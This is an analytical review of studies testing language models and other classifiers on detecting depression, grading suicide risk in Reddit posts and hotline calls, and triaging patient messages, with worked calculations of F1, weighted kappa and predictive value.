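The gap between API models and small open ones seems wider outside English. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, compared seven models on eight datasets of posts about depression or suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Mean zero-shot F1 across the datasets was 0.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for Gemini 2 Flash; among the open-weight models, it was 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 0.68 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.57 for Llama 3.2 11B and 0.36 for Ministral 8B. DeepSeek-R1 beat the larger Gemma 2, and on one of the Thai datasets it came within a point of the best API models.

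*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) tested models on everyday psychiatric decisions. Closed models did better than newer, smaller open models on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring, but not on triage or documentation. On average, newer models did better than older ones of the same size.

### A minimum ability to do the task

On some tasks, large models do little better than the smallest models that can do the task. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (Gulino and Petrucci, 2026) tested nine locally run models on identifying which of eight emotions, such as hopelessness or loneliness, appeared in Reddit posts. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters had a macro-F1 of 0.35, Gemma 2 with two billion reached 0.65, and the best model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion, reached 0.70. Recognising loneliness in a post is much easier than weighing half an hour of interview against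 the criteria for psychosis risk, which may be why the psychosis study found gains up to 70 billion parameters.

This minimum includes the ability to answer in the required format. In the psychosis study, only 30% of the ratings from Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, were usable as written. A repair program raised the share to 92%, so most of the unusable answers contained a rating in the wrong layout. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025) reports unreadable answers from small open models on 10–20% of clinical transcripts with zero-shot prompts and 1–4% with worked examples. If a study doesn't repair formatting errors or check for refusals, like those of the small Llama models described earlier, a low score is weak evidence that a model failed to understand the text.

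### Cautious models, liberal models and the mix of cases

Kim, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing large language models for detecting symptoms of depression/anxiety*, reported what looks like the best result for a small model. They tested whether five models could detect symptoms of depression or anxiety in 606 messages from patients with diabetes to their clinics. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.91, close to the 0.93 of the 405B version. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored only 0.81 because it missed about 98 of the 306 positive messages (recall 0.68), though it raised almost no false alarms (precision 1.00).

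The test was easy by design. Positive messages had to contain a keyword linked to depression or anxiety and have a negative tone, while negative messages had no such keyword and a neutral or positive tone. A psychiatrist then confirmed the labels. A program that only searched for the keywords would therefore have scored close to 1.

The researchers also collected 39 harder messages, in which people used negative words without necessarily being depressed or anxious. Five of the six models tested on these, including both Llama models and o1, had F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.70. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 0.84, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.97 because there were so few messages. Four of the models had a precision between 0.43 and 0.58.

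The main test was also almost balanced, with 306 positive and 300 negative messages, which favours a model that readily labels messages positive. Llama 8B's published scores are consistent with a recall of about 0.95 and a specificity of about 0.85, although other values are possible because of rounding. The table shows the results those rates would produce if only one message in ten were positive.

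| Model | Recall | Specificity | F1, half positive | F1, one in ten positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.68 | nearly 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The order of the two models reverses, although neither model has changed. If one message in ten were positive, about 59% of the messages Llama flags would be false alarms. The o1 figure probably makes o1 look better than it is, because real negative messages include many like the 39 hard ones.

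Changing the question also changed how the models ranked. Kim and colleagues had the models rate four symptoms from 0 to 3, as in the short PHQ-4 questionnaire, and counted a total of 6 or more as positive. Llama 8B's F1 was then 0.82, while o1's fell to 0.61 and DeepSeek-R1's to 0.51. A message that mentions only worry can score at most 3 points, so a model that rates only what the patient wrote will often give a total below the cutoff. That could explain why the reasoning models' scores fell the most.

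Skewed data have the opposite effect on models that label too many cases positive. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026), 11 open-weight models searched 358 notes from a Colombian psychiatric hospital for 109 concepts, such as guilt or delusions. Each prompt asked about one concept in one note, and most concepts were absent from most notes. Mistral 7B found 88% of the mentions, but its precision was 0.14 and its macro-F1 0.21. If a concept appears in 5% of notes, these rates imply a specificity of about 0.72. On a balanced test, the same recall and specificity would give an F1 of about 0.81.

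The Llama model in the interview study was similarly liberal, flagging nine in ten people. But not all small models are this liberal. The smallest Qwen3 model in Gulino and Petrucci's test had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.26.

### What fine-tuning a small model buys

Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested the same 11 models zero-shot, with up to five worked examples per concept, and after fine-tuning on 1,477 notes that a psychiatrist and a psychologist had annotated. The table shows macro-F1 for seven of them.

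| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 8B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Before fine-tuning, the models differed by as much as 40 points, and Qwen2.5 7B matched the 70B Llama. After fine-tuning, they were all within 11 points of one another, and the 8B Llama scored higher than the 70B. Worked examples helped most models but made Mistral Nemo assign the positive label much more often, which raised its recall from 0.53 to 0.88 and lowered its precision from 0.49 to 0.26.

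Some of the gain may come from the format rather than the training. The zero-shot models answered 109 separate questions per note, and each answer could be a false positive. The fine-tuned models listed all the concepts they found in a note and quoted the words that supported each one.

An older method, a set of hand-built word patterns developed from the same notes, had a macro-F1 of 0.85 on the 88 concepts it covered. It beat every zero-shot and few-shot model, and several fine-tuned models did only slightly better. The task suits word patterns because a model only had to detect that a note mentioned a symptom, not decide whether the patient had it.

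Fine-tuned models can also lose accuracy in a new setting. On notes from a second Colombian hospital, macro-F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.16. The larger models generally lost less, and Qwen2.5 7B lost the most, mainly because it missed more mentions. Model size may therefore matter again when a clinic uses a model that another hospital trained.

Sharing such a model risks privacy because it might reproduce text from its training notes. Frydman-Gani and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning Mistral Small on artificial notes built from short phrases that contained no identifying details. Training took about four hours on one graphics card, and macro-F1 reached 0.79, compared with 0.86 for training on real notes. Much of that performance depended on extra labels that the older method's word patterns supplied for the artificial notes; without them, the score was only 0.49.

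Fine-tuning can make up for a model's smaller size on a specific task. *Mental-LLM* fine-tuned Alpaca and FLAN-T5, which trailed GPT-4 by 15 to 18 points in Jia and colleagues' yes/no results. According to the later review, the fine-tuned versions outperformed GPT-4 by 4.8% in balanced accuracy.

A fine-tuned language model may not be much better than a simpler classifier. *Mental Disorders Detection in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kuzmin, Strepetov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using 557 Russian essays, 110 of them by people with clinically diagnosed depression. A fine-tuned language model with at most nine billion parameters had a macro-F1 of 0.884, compared with 0.858 for a classifier trained on counts of linguistic features, such as parts of speech. With about 111 essays in the test set, that is a difference of roughly two essays.

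### How current the tests are

There appear to be no published psychiatric classification results for any model released in the second half of 2026. The newest API models in the diagnostic tests described so far are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Even *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (November 2026) used GPT-5 mini, accessed in December 2025, as its closed model. Its open-weight models, which include Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, are older.

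Newer small models have repeatedly overtaken older large ones, but the API models have also improved, so the size of the current gap between small open models and large API models is unknown. A clinic choosing between them would have to test current models of both kinds on its own labelled notes, with the disorders in their usual proportions.

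## Suicide-risk posts in four levels: detecting danger without grading it

Suicide risk is a judgement about how much danger a person is in, not a disorder. Someone can be suicidal with depression, with schizophrenia or with no diagnosis. Triage depends on this judgement because a person who sometimes wishes not to exist may need a conversation this week, while a person with a plan for tonight needs help now.

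Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether models can tell such people apart from a single post. In May 2026 they collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and Kim, a psychiatrist, assigned each post one of four risk levels. The levels draw on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, whose five steps of suicidal thinking run from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with the intent to carry it out (*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, 2026).

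| Level | What the post contains | Response it calls for | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Worry about someone else, shared resources or a general mention of suicide | Make sure help is easy to find | 127 |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | Direct contact, a safety plan and follow-up | 54 |
| Behavior | Thoughts about a method, access to means or escalating distress | Prompt assessment and limits on access to means | 123 |
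| Attempt | A past or current attempt, a goodbye or an immediate plan | Emergency care | 212 |

English guidance, summarised in the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, has moved away from sorting people into risk levels and towards asking what each person needs to stay safe. One objection to such levels is that they predict later suicide poorly. The test measures only whether a model rates a post as the psychiatrist did. Nobody followed up the people who wrote the posts, so the test can't show how well the levels predict suicide.

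### Scoring an ordered scale

Accuracy and macro-F1 treat all wrong levels alike. Calling an Attempt post "Behavior" costs the same as calling it "Indicator", although the first writer would still get a prompt assessment and the second would get a list of phone numbers. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) adapts Cohen's kappa to count the size of each error:

QWK = 1 − (average squared distance between the model's levels and the reference levels) / (the same average expected if the model's answers were shuffled among the posts)

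An error of one level counts as 1, two levels as 4, and three levels as 9. The result is interpreted like an ordinary kappa.

Suppose there are 40 posts, ten at each level, and two classifiers that each get 30 right. The first calls five Indicator posts "Ideation" and five Ideation posts "Indicator". The second mixes up Indicator and Attempt in the same way. Both have an accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.75. The average squared distance is 10 × 1 / 40 = 0.25 for the first classifier and 10 × 9 / 40 = 2.25 for the second, and randomly shuffling the predictions would give an average of 2.5 for either. Their QWKs are therefore 0.90 and 0.10.

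QWK penalizes grading someone too low as much as grading them too high by the same number of levels. Krishnan and colleagues also report a high-risk F1, which counts Behavior and Attempt as positive and the other two levels as negative.

### A moderation service against prompted models

Many companies that run chatbots or forums already use a moderation service, a program that checks text for harmful content. The researchers tested OpenAI's, which is free and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of three kinds of self-harm content. They combined the three scores and chose cutoffs to divide the result into four levels.

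Krishnan and colleagues gave the language models a prompt that Kim had written. The prompt defines each risk level in one line, gives four short phrases with their correct levels, and asks for a single letter as the answer. They call this zero-shot, though the four phrases amount to very brief worked examples.

The table shows the main results. The first row is calculated from the number of posts at each level.

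| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | QWK | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Attempt" | 0.411 | 0.146 | 0 | 0.787 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.494 | 0.395 | 0.604 | 0.860 |
| Word counts, trained | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.858 |
| MentalBERT, trained | 0.539 | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.818 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.446 | 0.456 | 0.550 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.494 | 0.498 | 0.684 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.599 | 0.833 |
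| GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4o | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.625 | 0.724 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.656 | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.696 | 0.836 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, step by step | 0.450 | 0.435 | 0.468 | 0.710 |

The moderation service has the highest high-risk F1 but one of the lowest macro-F1 scores. Its main fault is overusing the top level, "Attempt", which it assigned to 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts. A service that acted on those labels would send emergency help to many people who needed something else.

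Because 335 of the 516 posts are high risk, always answering "Attempt" would score a high-risk F1 of 0.787, only 0.073 below the service's 0.860. That 0.860 could mean that the service found all 335 high-risk posts and wrongly escalated 109 of the other 181, or that it missed 66 high-risk posts and wrongly escalated only 21 others.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, graded risk best. Its lead over the moderation service is clear on macro-F1, where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but not on QWK, where they do. Krishnan and colleagues write that open-weight models identified the risk levels far better than the moderation service. By QWK, that is true only of Llama, since Qwen3 and Gemma scored slightly below the service.

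Several prompted models were also worse than the constant answer at separating high risk from low. GPT-4o's high-risk F1 of 0.724 means it gave a low-risk level to at least 42 of the 335 high-risk posts, and possibly to as many as 145. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised only 94 of the 212 Attempt posts, even when prompted to choose the higher level if in doubt. Judging by its published scores, the moderation service recognised at least 167. If the worst mistake is missing an emergency, a model that grades the four levels less accurately may therefore be preferable.

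### Why the moderation scores don't work as grades

OpenAI describes each moderation score as the model's confidence that a text contains a given kind of content, which is different from how severe that content is. "I want to die" can score high without any sign of a plan, because it leaves little doubt about its subject. OpenAI also warns that developers may need to adjust their cutoffs as it updates the model.

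The cutoffs explain some of the overuse of "Attempt". In the simpler version of the test, any score above 0.70 counted as Attempt, and a higher cutoff would have produced fewer such labels. Krishnan and colleagues chose the cutoffs by eye from the spread of scores across the graded posts. A systematic search might have found better ones, but the scores for neighbouring levels overlap so much that no cutoffs would separate them cleanly.

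The F1 scores below show the levels where the prompted model gained most. Two of them, the service's for Behavior and Claude's for Ideation, are calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Indicator | Ideation | Behavior | Attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.415 | 0.175 | 0.278 | 0.712 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.786 | 0.319 | 0.467 | 0.676 |

More than half of Claude's lead in macro-F1 comes from Indicator posts, in which people worry about a friend or share advice. One of the four phrases in the prompt describes these posts. A moderation service is meant to detect self-harm content regardless of whom it concerns, so it has little need to distinguish a worried friend from a person at risk. Much of the prompt's benefit therefore came from having Claude identify who was in danger, and Claude was much less reliable at grading the danger to the writer.

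OpenAI's moderation service is based on GPT-4o, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. GPT-4o with the clinical prompt had a macro-F1 of 0.509, against the service's 0.395, which suggests that the question matters as well as the underlying model. But OpenAI trained the service for a different job, so the gap can't be attributed to the question alone. Three wordings of the clinical prompt gave Gemini similar scores, between 0.508 and 0.526. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the same models with a prompt that names the levels without definitions.

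The service's ability to detect danger didn't carry over to a second test either. This test used 405 single sentences written by a clinician, some about suicide at various risk levels and others ordinary, such as "My shoes are tied." The service's high-risk F1 fell to 0.403, below the 0.50 that comes from flagging every sentence. The reported figures suggest that it missed too many high-risk sentences, although Krishnan and colleagues blame too many escalations. The service gave 189 sentences the wrong level, and these include every sentence it put on the wrong side of the line between high and low risk. With at most 189 such errors, an F1 of 0.403 is possible only if it found at most 63 of the 135 high-risk sentences. Cutoffs chosen for long Reddit posts may not suit short sentences.

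### Trained classifiers also neglect the smallest level

The trained word-count classifier had the second-highest accuracy of any method, 0.568, but it never predicted "Ideation", even though the levels were weighted equally in training to discourage this. This lost it at most 54 correct answers out of a possible 516, or about 10 points of accuracy, but it set one of the four F1 scores in the macro average to zero. Zero-shot models are therefore not the only ones that neglect small classes, and most of the prompted models had a higher macro-F1 than this classifier on these posts.

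Krishnan and colleagues write that all four trained classifiers had a lower macro-F1 than every zero-shot model, but in their table MentalBERT scored 0.487, higher than zero-shot Gemma 3n at 0.456. The classifiers also received little training. Each learned from about 43 Ideation posts, and the researchers left MentalBERT itself unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

Fuller training seems to work much better. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,635 posts from the same forum, graded with the same four level names. A fine-tuned encoder, MentalRoBERTa, had a weighted F1 of 0.764, and a combination of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models reached 0.840. On the 516 posts, weighted F1 was 0.546 for MentalBERT and 0.616 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

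Feng and colleagues' data and Kim's rubric use the same level names but define them differently. A hopeless post that never mentions suicide is an Indicator in Feng's scheme and Ideation in Kim's, and a plan for tonight is Behavior in Feng's and Attempt in Kim's. Feng's rules depend on whether a post mentions suicide or an attempt, which is probably easier to learn than a psychiatrist's sense of urgency. Only 7% of Feng's posts were labelled Attempt, compared with 41% of Kim's, so performance on the most urgent level also has little effect on Feng's weighted score.

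### When step-by-step reasoning helped

Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering lowered its macro-F1 from 0.562 to 0.435 and its QWK from 0.696 to 0.468 on the Reddit posts, but raised its accuracy from 0.721 to 0.765 on the clinician's short sentences. GPT-5.5, which reasons by default, ranked in the middle of the models on the Reddit posts and had the highest QWK on the short sentences, 0.896.

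Even on the short sentences, though, reasoning lowered Claude's QWK from 0.878 to 0.830. Claude misclassified 113 sentences without reasoning, almost all by one level. Reasoning reduced that number to 95, but those errors added up to about 112 levels, so some were off by two or three. Whether reasoning helped depends on whether a few large errors are worse than many small ones, which is probably the case in triage.

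Krishnan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model resolve ambiguities in a short statement but leads it away from the rubric in a long, rambling post. That is plausible, but the two sets differ in more than length, since the short statements were written to illustrate a risk level and the long posts were written by people in distress.

The researchers set aside 64 Reddit posts as a source of worked examples and tested Claude on the remaining 452. With 32 examples in the prompt, QWK rose from 0.698 to 0.769, but macro-F1 hardly changed with any number of examples. The examples made Claude's errors smaller but didn't make it much better at the rare Ideation level.

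### One psychiatrist's rubric

Kim wrote the level definitions, the prompt and all 516 reference labels. He wrote the prompt before grading any posts, so he couldn't have fitted it to the labels, but both reflect his view of what counts as urgent. Part of the prompted models' advantage over the moderation service comes from having that view in their prompt, since the service had no access to it.

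Kim and two other psychiatrists regraded 20 of the posts. The weighted kappas between pairs of raters were 0.938 to 0.957, and no two raters differed by more than one level. This agreement is encouraging, but the sample is small. A random sample of 20 would contain about two Ideation posts, and the true rate of disagreements of more than one level could be as high as about 14% even though none appeared in these 20 posts.

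The researchers favoured posts that seemed to belong to less common levels, so each level's share of the sample doesn't reflect how common it is on the forum. Every post came from a crisis forum, so the Reddit test doesn't measure how often a model would flag ordinary messages. Ahn and Kim did the work at Wondi AI, a company in this field that may have a commercial interest in showing that free moderation services are not enough.

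### The conversation before the message

In a chatbot conversation, earlier messages can affect how well a model detects suicide risk. Kalinich and colleagues found in a preregistered experiment that models, unlike clinicians, got worse at spotting suicidal statements as a conversation grew. They then tested the 12 best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The content of the conversation explained the decline better than its length, and adversarial text, written to mislead a model, reduced performance the most.

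Repeating the instructions raised F1 on therapy transcripts by a median of 0.12 and recovered 89% of the loss, which suggests that the models could still recognise the statement but had partly lost track of the task. On one kind of adversarial text, it raised F1 by only 0.08 and recovered 38% of the loss. Developers can easily repeat instructions, so a test that leaves this out may understate what a well-built system can do. The experiment tested only whether models could detect a suicidal statement, so it doesn't show whether their grading of risk worsens in the same way.

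### Hotline calls

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection*, Deng, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested 64 models on complete conversations. Their benchmark, PsyCrisisBench, contains transcripts of 540 calls, averaging 33 minutes each, to a hotline in Hangzhou, China. The models answered four yes-or-no questions about each caller. The reference answers came from a questionnaire that the hotline's operators completed for each call.

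Two other trained operators read the transcripts and answered the same questions. The table gives F1 scores. The first column is calculated from the number of callers in each group, assuming that the published scores are for the positive answer.

| Question | Always "yes" | Best model, zero-shot | Best model, four examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.603 | 0.654 | 0.709 | 0.805 | 0.729 |
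| Suicidal thoughts | 0.722 | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| Suicide plan | 0.533 | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.753 | 0.772 |
| High risk | 0.667 | 0.896 | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.897 |

The abstract describes the models as comparable or superior to the operators on plans and overall risk. They scored slightly higher than the operators only when the prompt contained four worked examples. In the zero-shot test, the best model matched the operators on those two questions and did worse on the others. The comparison also favors the models, because the best of 64 was picked after the scores were known and the operators were used to hearing callers rather than reading error-filled transcripts.

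The high scores for overall risk don't show that the models can grade danger. Under the hotline's rules, a high-risk caller must have suicidal thoughts plus either a specific plan or enough other risk factors. In this sample, 305 callers had suicidal thoughts, and 270 of them were high risk. A program that correctly identified every caller with suicidal thoughts and labeled them all high risk would have an F1 of 0.94, higher than any model or operator achieved. The researchers also chose the calls so that half were high risk, which makes precision higher than it would be on the hotline's usual calls.

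Depression was the hardest question for the models. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because transcripts lose the caller's tone of voice, and because models use "depression" in its everyday sense while the questionnaire follows clinical criteria. The second explanation fits the large gain from fine-tuning on 520 earlier calls, because fine-tuning can teach a model the hotline's definition but can't recover the tone missing from the transcripts.

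On the long transcripts, Qwen3 models generally recognised depression better with reasoning switched on, so reasoning does not always harm performance on long texts. On the other three questions, the effect varied from model to model. Some small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, scored below chance mainly because the researchers counted every answer in the wrong format as an error.

### Leaving the grade to a clinician

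A service can also use a model only to detect danger, not to grade its severity. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Claude Opus 4.7 read each finished conversation between a user and a mental health chatbot called Sona. If it found evidence of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm, it raised an alert, and a clinician assessed how serious the risk was.

This arrangement avoids the four-level problem, but the clinician sees only the conversations that the model flags and so never grades the cases it misses. The check also begins only after the conversation ends. Until then, Sona has to respond by itself, with instructions to ask directly about safety when several indirect warning signs occur together.

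## Triage of 1,000 people: what the measured error rates would do

Suppose 1,000 adults contact a clinic and 146 of them have major depression, the same share as in the interview study. Each person answers the same five interview questions, and the clinic runs one of the two models that Zhu and colleagues tested. Based on the earlier calculations from the models' scores, GPT-4.1 Mini has a recall of 0.284 and a specificity of 0.964, and Llama-3-8B has a recall of 0.938 and a specificity of 0.102.

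GPT-4.1 Mini would find about 41 of the 146 depressed people, miss 105, and wrongly flag 31 people who are not depressed. Llama would find 137 and miss 9, but wrongly flag 767.

The table compares both models with the PHQ-9, whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85 in the meta-analysis mentioned earlier. The lower half repeats the calculation for a service where only 5% of people are depressed.

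| Per 1,000 people | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Depressed among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **146 depressed (14.6%)** | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 41 | 105 | 31 | 57% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | 137 | 9 | 767 | 15% | 9% |
| PHQ-9 | 124 | 22 | 128 | 49% | 3% |
| **50 depressed (5%)** | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 14 | 36 | 34 | 29% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47 | 3 | 853 | 5% | 3% |
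| PHQ-9 | 43 | 7 | 143 | 23% | 1% |

Ordinary care also misses many people. Zhu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which general practitioners correctly identified 47.3% of patients with depression. At that rate, general practitioners would find 69 of the 146, more than GPT-4.1 Mini but far fewer than the PHQ-9.

### Predictive value and prevalence

Precision, or positive predictive value, depends on how common the disorder is:

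positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For GPT-4.1 Mini at 5% prevalence, the share of flagged people who have depression is (0.284 × 0.05) / (0.284 × 0.05 + 0.036 × 0.95), or about 0.29. This is lower than at a higher prevalence with the same error rates, because there are fewer depressed people to find and more people without depression to flag by mistake.

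The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of having the disorder. It does not depend on prevalence. The ratio is about 8 for GPT-4.1 Mini, 5.7 for the PHQ-9 and 1.04 for Llama. A positive result from GPT-4.1 Mini is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of depression than a positive PHQ-9, although the model detects far fewer of the people with depression.

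### Why the rates may not carry over

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the model moves to a new clinic. They often don't, partly because the patients differ. Mild depression is harder to detect than severe depression, so sensitivity would probably be lower at a service with milder cases. Patients without depression may have anxiety or grief, which a model can mistake for depression, and these errors would lower specificity. The text given to the model would usually differ too, since few clinics ask new patients for a 15-minute recording about recent events.

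Small changes in specificity have a large effect on precision when a disorder is rare. If GPT-4.1 Mini's specificity fell from 0.964 to 0.90 in the clinic with 5% prevalence, it would wrongly flag 95 people instead of 34, and its precision would drop from 29% to 13%.

The original estimate is also imprecise. GPT-4.1 Mini's recall was measured on about 81 depressed people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.39. In the first clinic, that range corresponds to finding 29 to 57 cases, even if nothing about the patients or the text changed.

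Results from other studies vary far more. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from eight studies of older GPT models that screened for depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or suicide risk. GPT-4 had a pooled sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.77. At those rates, it would find 121 cases and wrongly flag 196 people in the first clinic. But the pooled figures are almost no help in predicting a particular clinic's results, because the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, ran from 0.02 to 1.00 for sensitivity and from 0.10 to 0.99 for specificity.

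Even the PHQ-9's accuracy varies between settings. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* covers 20 PHQ-9 studies in sub-Saharan Africa. The lowest sensitivity was 0.27 and the highest 0.95, while specificity lay between 0.59 and 0.99. The results varied this much partly because the studies used cutoffs from 4 to 15. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found that the best cutoff ranged from 3 to 18 across the 100 studies in the meta-analysis behind the 0.85 figures. Half of those studies had 28 or fewer people with depression, so chance probably explains much of the range. A clinic that adopts the PHQ-9 can at least search those 100 studies for patients like its own, which it can't do for a particular model and prompt.

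### Which error costs most

If a clinic will see everyone eventually, a model can still help decide the order. If the clinic saw the people GPT-4.1 Mini flags first and everyone else in random order, the 41 depressed people it flags would move from an average place of about 500 in the queue to about 36, while the 105 it misses would move back to about 536, which is a reasonable trade. With Llama, the 137 depressed people it flags would move up only to about 452, and the 9 it misses would move back to about 952.

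The serious error in triage is placing someone who needs help soon behind people who can wait. A clinic with 100 appointments this week should therefore check how many of its most urgent patients would be among the 100 people the model ranks highest. This requires a score for each person, because yes-or-no answers leave hundreds of people tied.

When a model screens people before a clinician sees them, those it clears may get no assessment at all. Missed cases do the most harm, so the service should require high recall and then check how many assessments it takes to find one case. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it takes fewer than two, but the model misses too many cases to be a useful screen. With the PHQ-9, it takes two. With Llama, it takes 6.6, barely better than the 6.8 needed when the clinic assesses everyone.

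A stricter standard applies when a negative result closes the case. The disorder should then be much less common among the people turned away than among everyone who contacted the service. GPT-4.1 Mini would not meet this standard in either clinic. In the one with 5% prevalence, 96% of the people it cleared would be free of depression, compared with 95% of all the people there. In the first clinic, a test with the PHQ-9's specificity would need a recall of about 0.95 to bring the share of depressed people among those cleared down to 1%.

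When a service tells users a diagnosis, false positives are the main concern, because users may act on the answer before anyone checks it. The service should be judged by its precision for each disorder, calculated at the prevalence among its actual users. GPT-4.1 Mini would be wrong about 43% of the people it told they had depression in the first clinic and 71% in the second. The service also has to make sure users don't take "no depression" to mean they are well.

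### A diagnosis is not an urgency level

Even a perfect depression classifier couldn't rank the 146 depressed people by urgency. A queue sorted by depression would put someone with stable depression who needs a repeat prescription ahead of someone with no diagnosed disorder who, after a sudden loss, plans to end their life tonight.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, sort messages by the response they need. Under their rules for mental health messages, the diagnosis does little to determine that response. Mild anxiety calls for self-care or an ordinary appointment, depending on how long it has lasted and how much it interferes with life. Worsening depression and suicidal thoughts without a plan both call for a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours. Active suicidal intent or a plan calls for emergency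 care. Someone with a known condition and no new warning signs usually gets a lower triage level.

One finding from the interview study suggests that a diagnostic model might still help decide who is seen first. In their later paper, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Mini was more likely to diagnose depression, anxiety or PTSD when its explanation mentioned impaired functioning. Someone who can no longer work or look after their children may deserve an earlier appointment, so this tendency could be useful in a queue even if it lowers the model's recall somewhat. The researchers could not test this because they had no urgency labels.

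### Direct tests of triage in general medicine

Zhou and Li's own test covered general medicine, and mental health was only a small part of the rules. They took 300 messages from a public collection of online questions to doctors and sorted them into four levels: 144 called for self-care, 93 for an ordinary appointment, 37 for urgent review and 26 for emergency care. Six language models classified the messages with zero, four or twelve worked examples.

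Qwen3 8B had the best zero-shot macro-F1, at 0.385. With twelve examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.475, the highest in the study. The table shows the four language models with the highest macro-F1, each at its best setting, and two trained classifiers. The emergency counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Emergencies recognised (of 26) | Emergencies labelled self-care or ordinary appointment |
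|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, trained on balanced classes | 0.321 | 17 | 7 |
| BioBERT, trained | 0.378 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.404 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.444 | 15 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.464 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.475 | 17 | 0 |

BioBERT, an encoder pretrained on biomedical papers, recognised only 7 of the 26 emergencies and gave 8 of them one of the two lowest levels. The word-count classifier recognised as many emergencies as Claude did, but its other mistakes were worse. The four language models in the table gave every emergency at least the "urgent" level, but with only 26 emergencies, the true rate of serious misses could be as high as about 11%. The published confidence interval of 0 to 0 is misleading because the researchers calculated it by resampling their data, which can't produce an error that never occurred.

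Macro-F1 does not show whether a model tends to rate messages too low or too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 8 of the 37 urgent messages too low, while GPT-4o mini rated only one too low. But GPT-4o mini's published scores imply that it rated 88 of the 144 self-care messages too high. A service with enough staff might prefer GPT-4o mini despite its lower macro-F1, but a service already behind on its messages might not be able to use it.

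The labels are a weak point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the messages, then the two researchers reviewed the labels and changed 38% of them. No clinician took part. Starting from one Claude model's labels may have favoured the other Claude model. The trained classifiers probably did worse because they learned from 700 messages with Sonnet 4.5's uncorrected labels.

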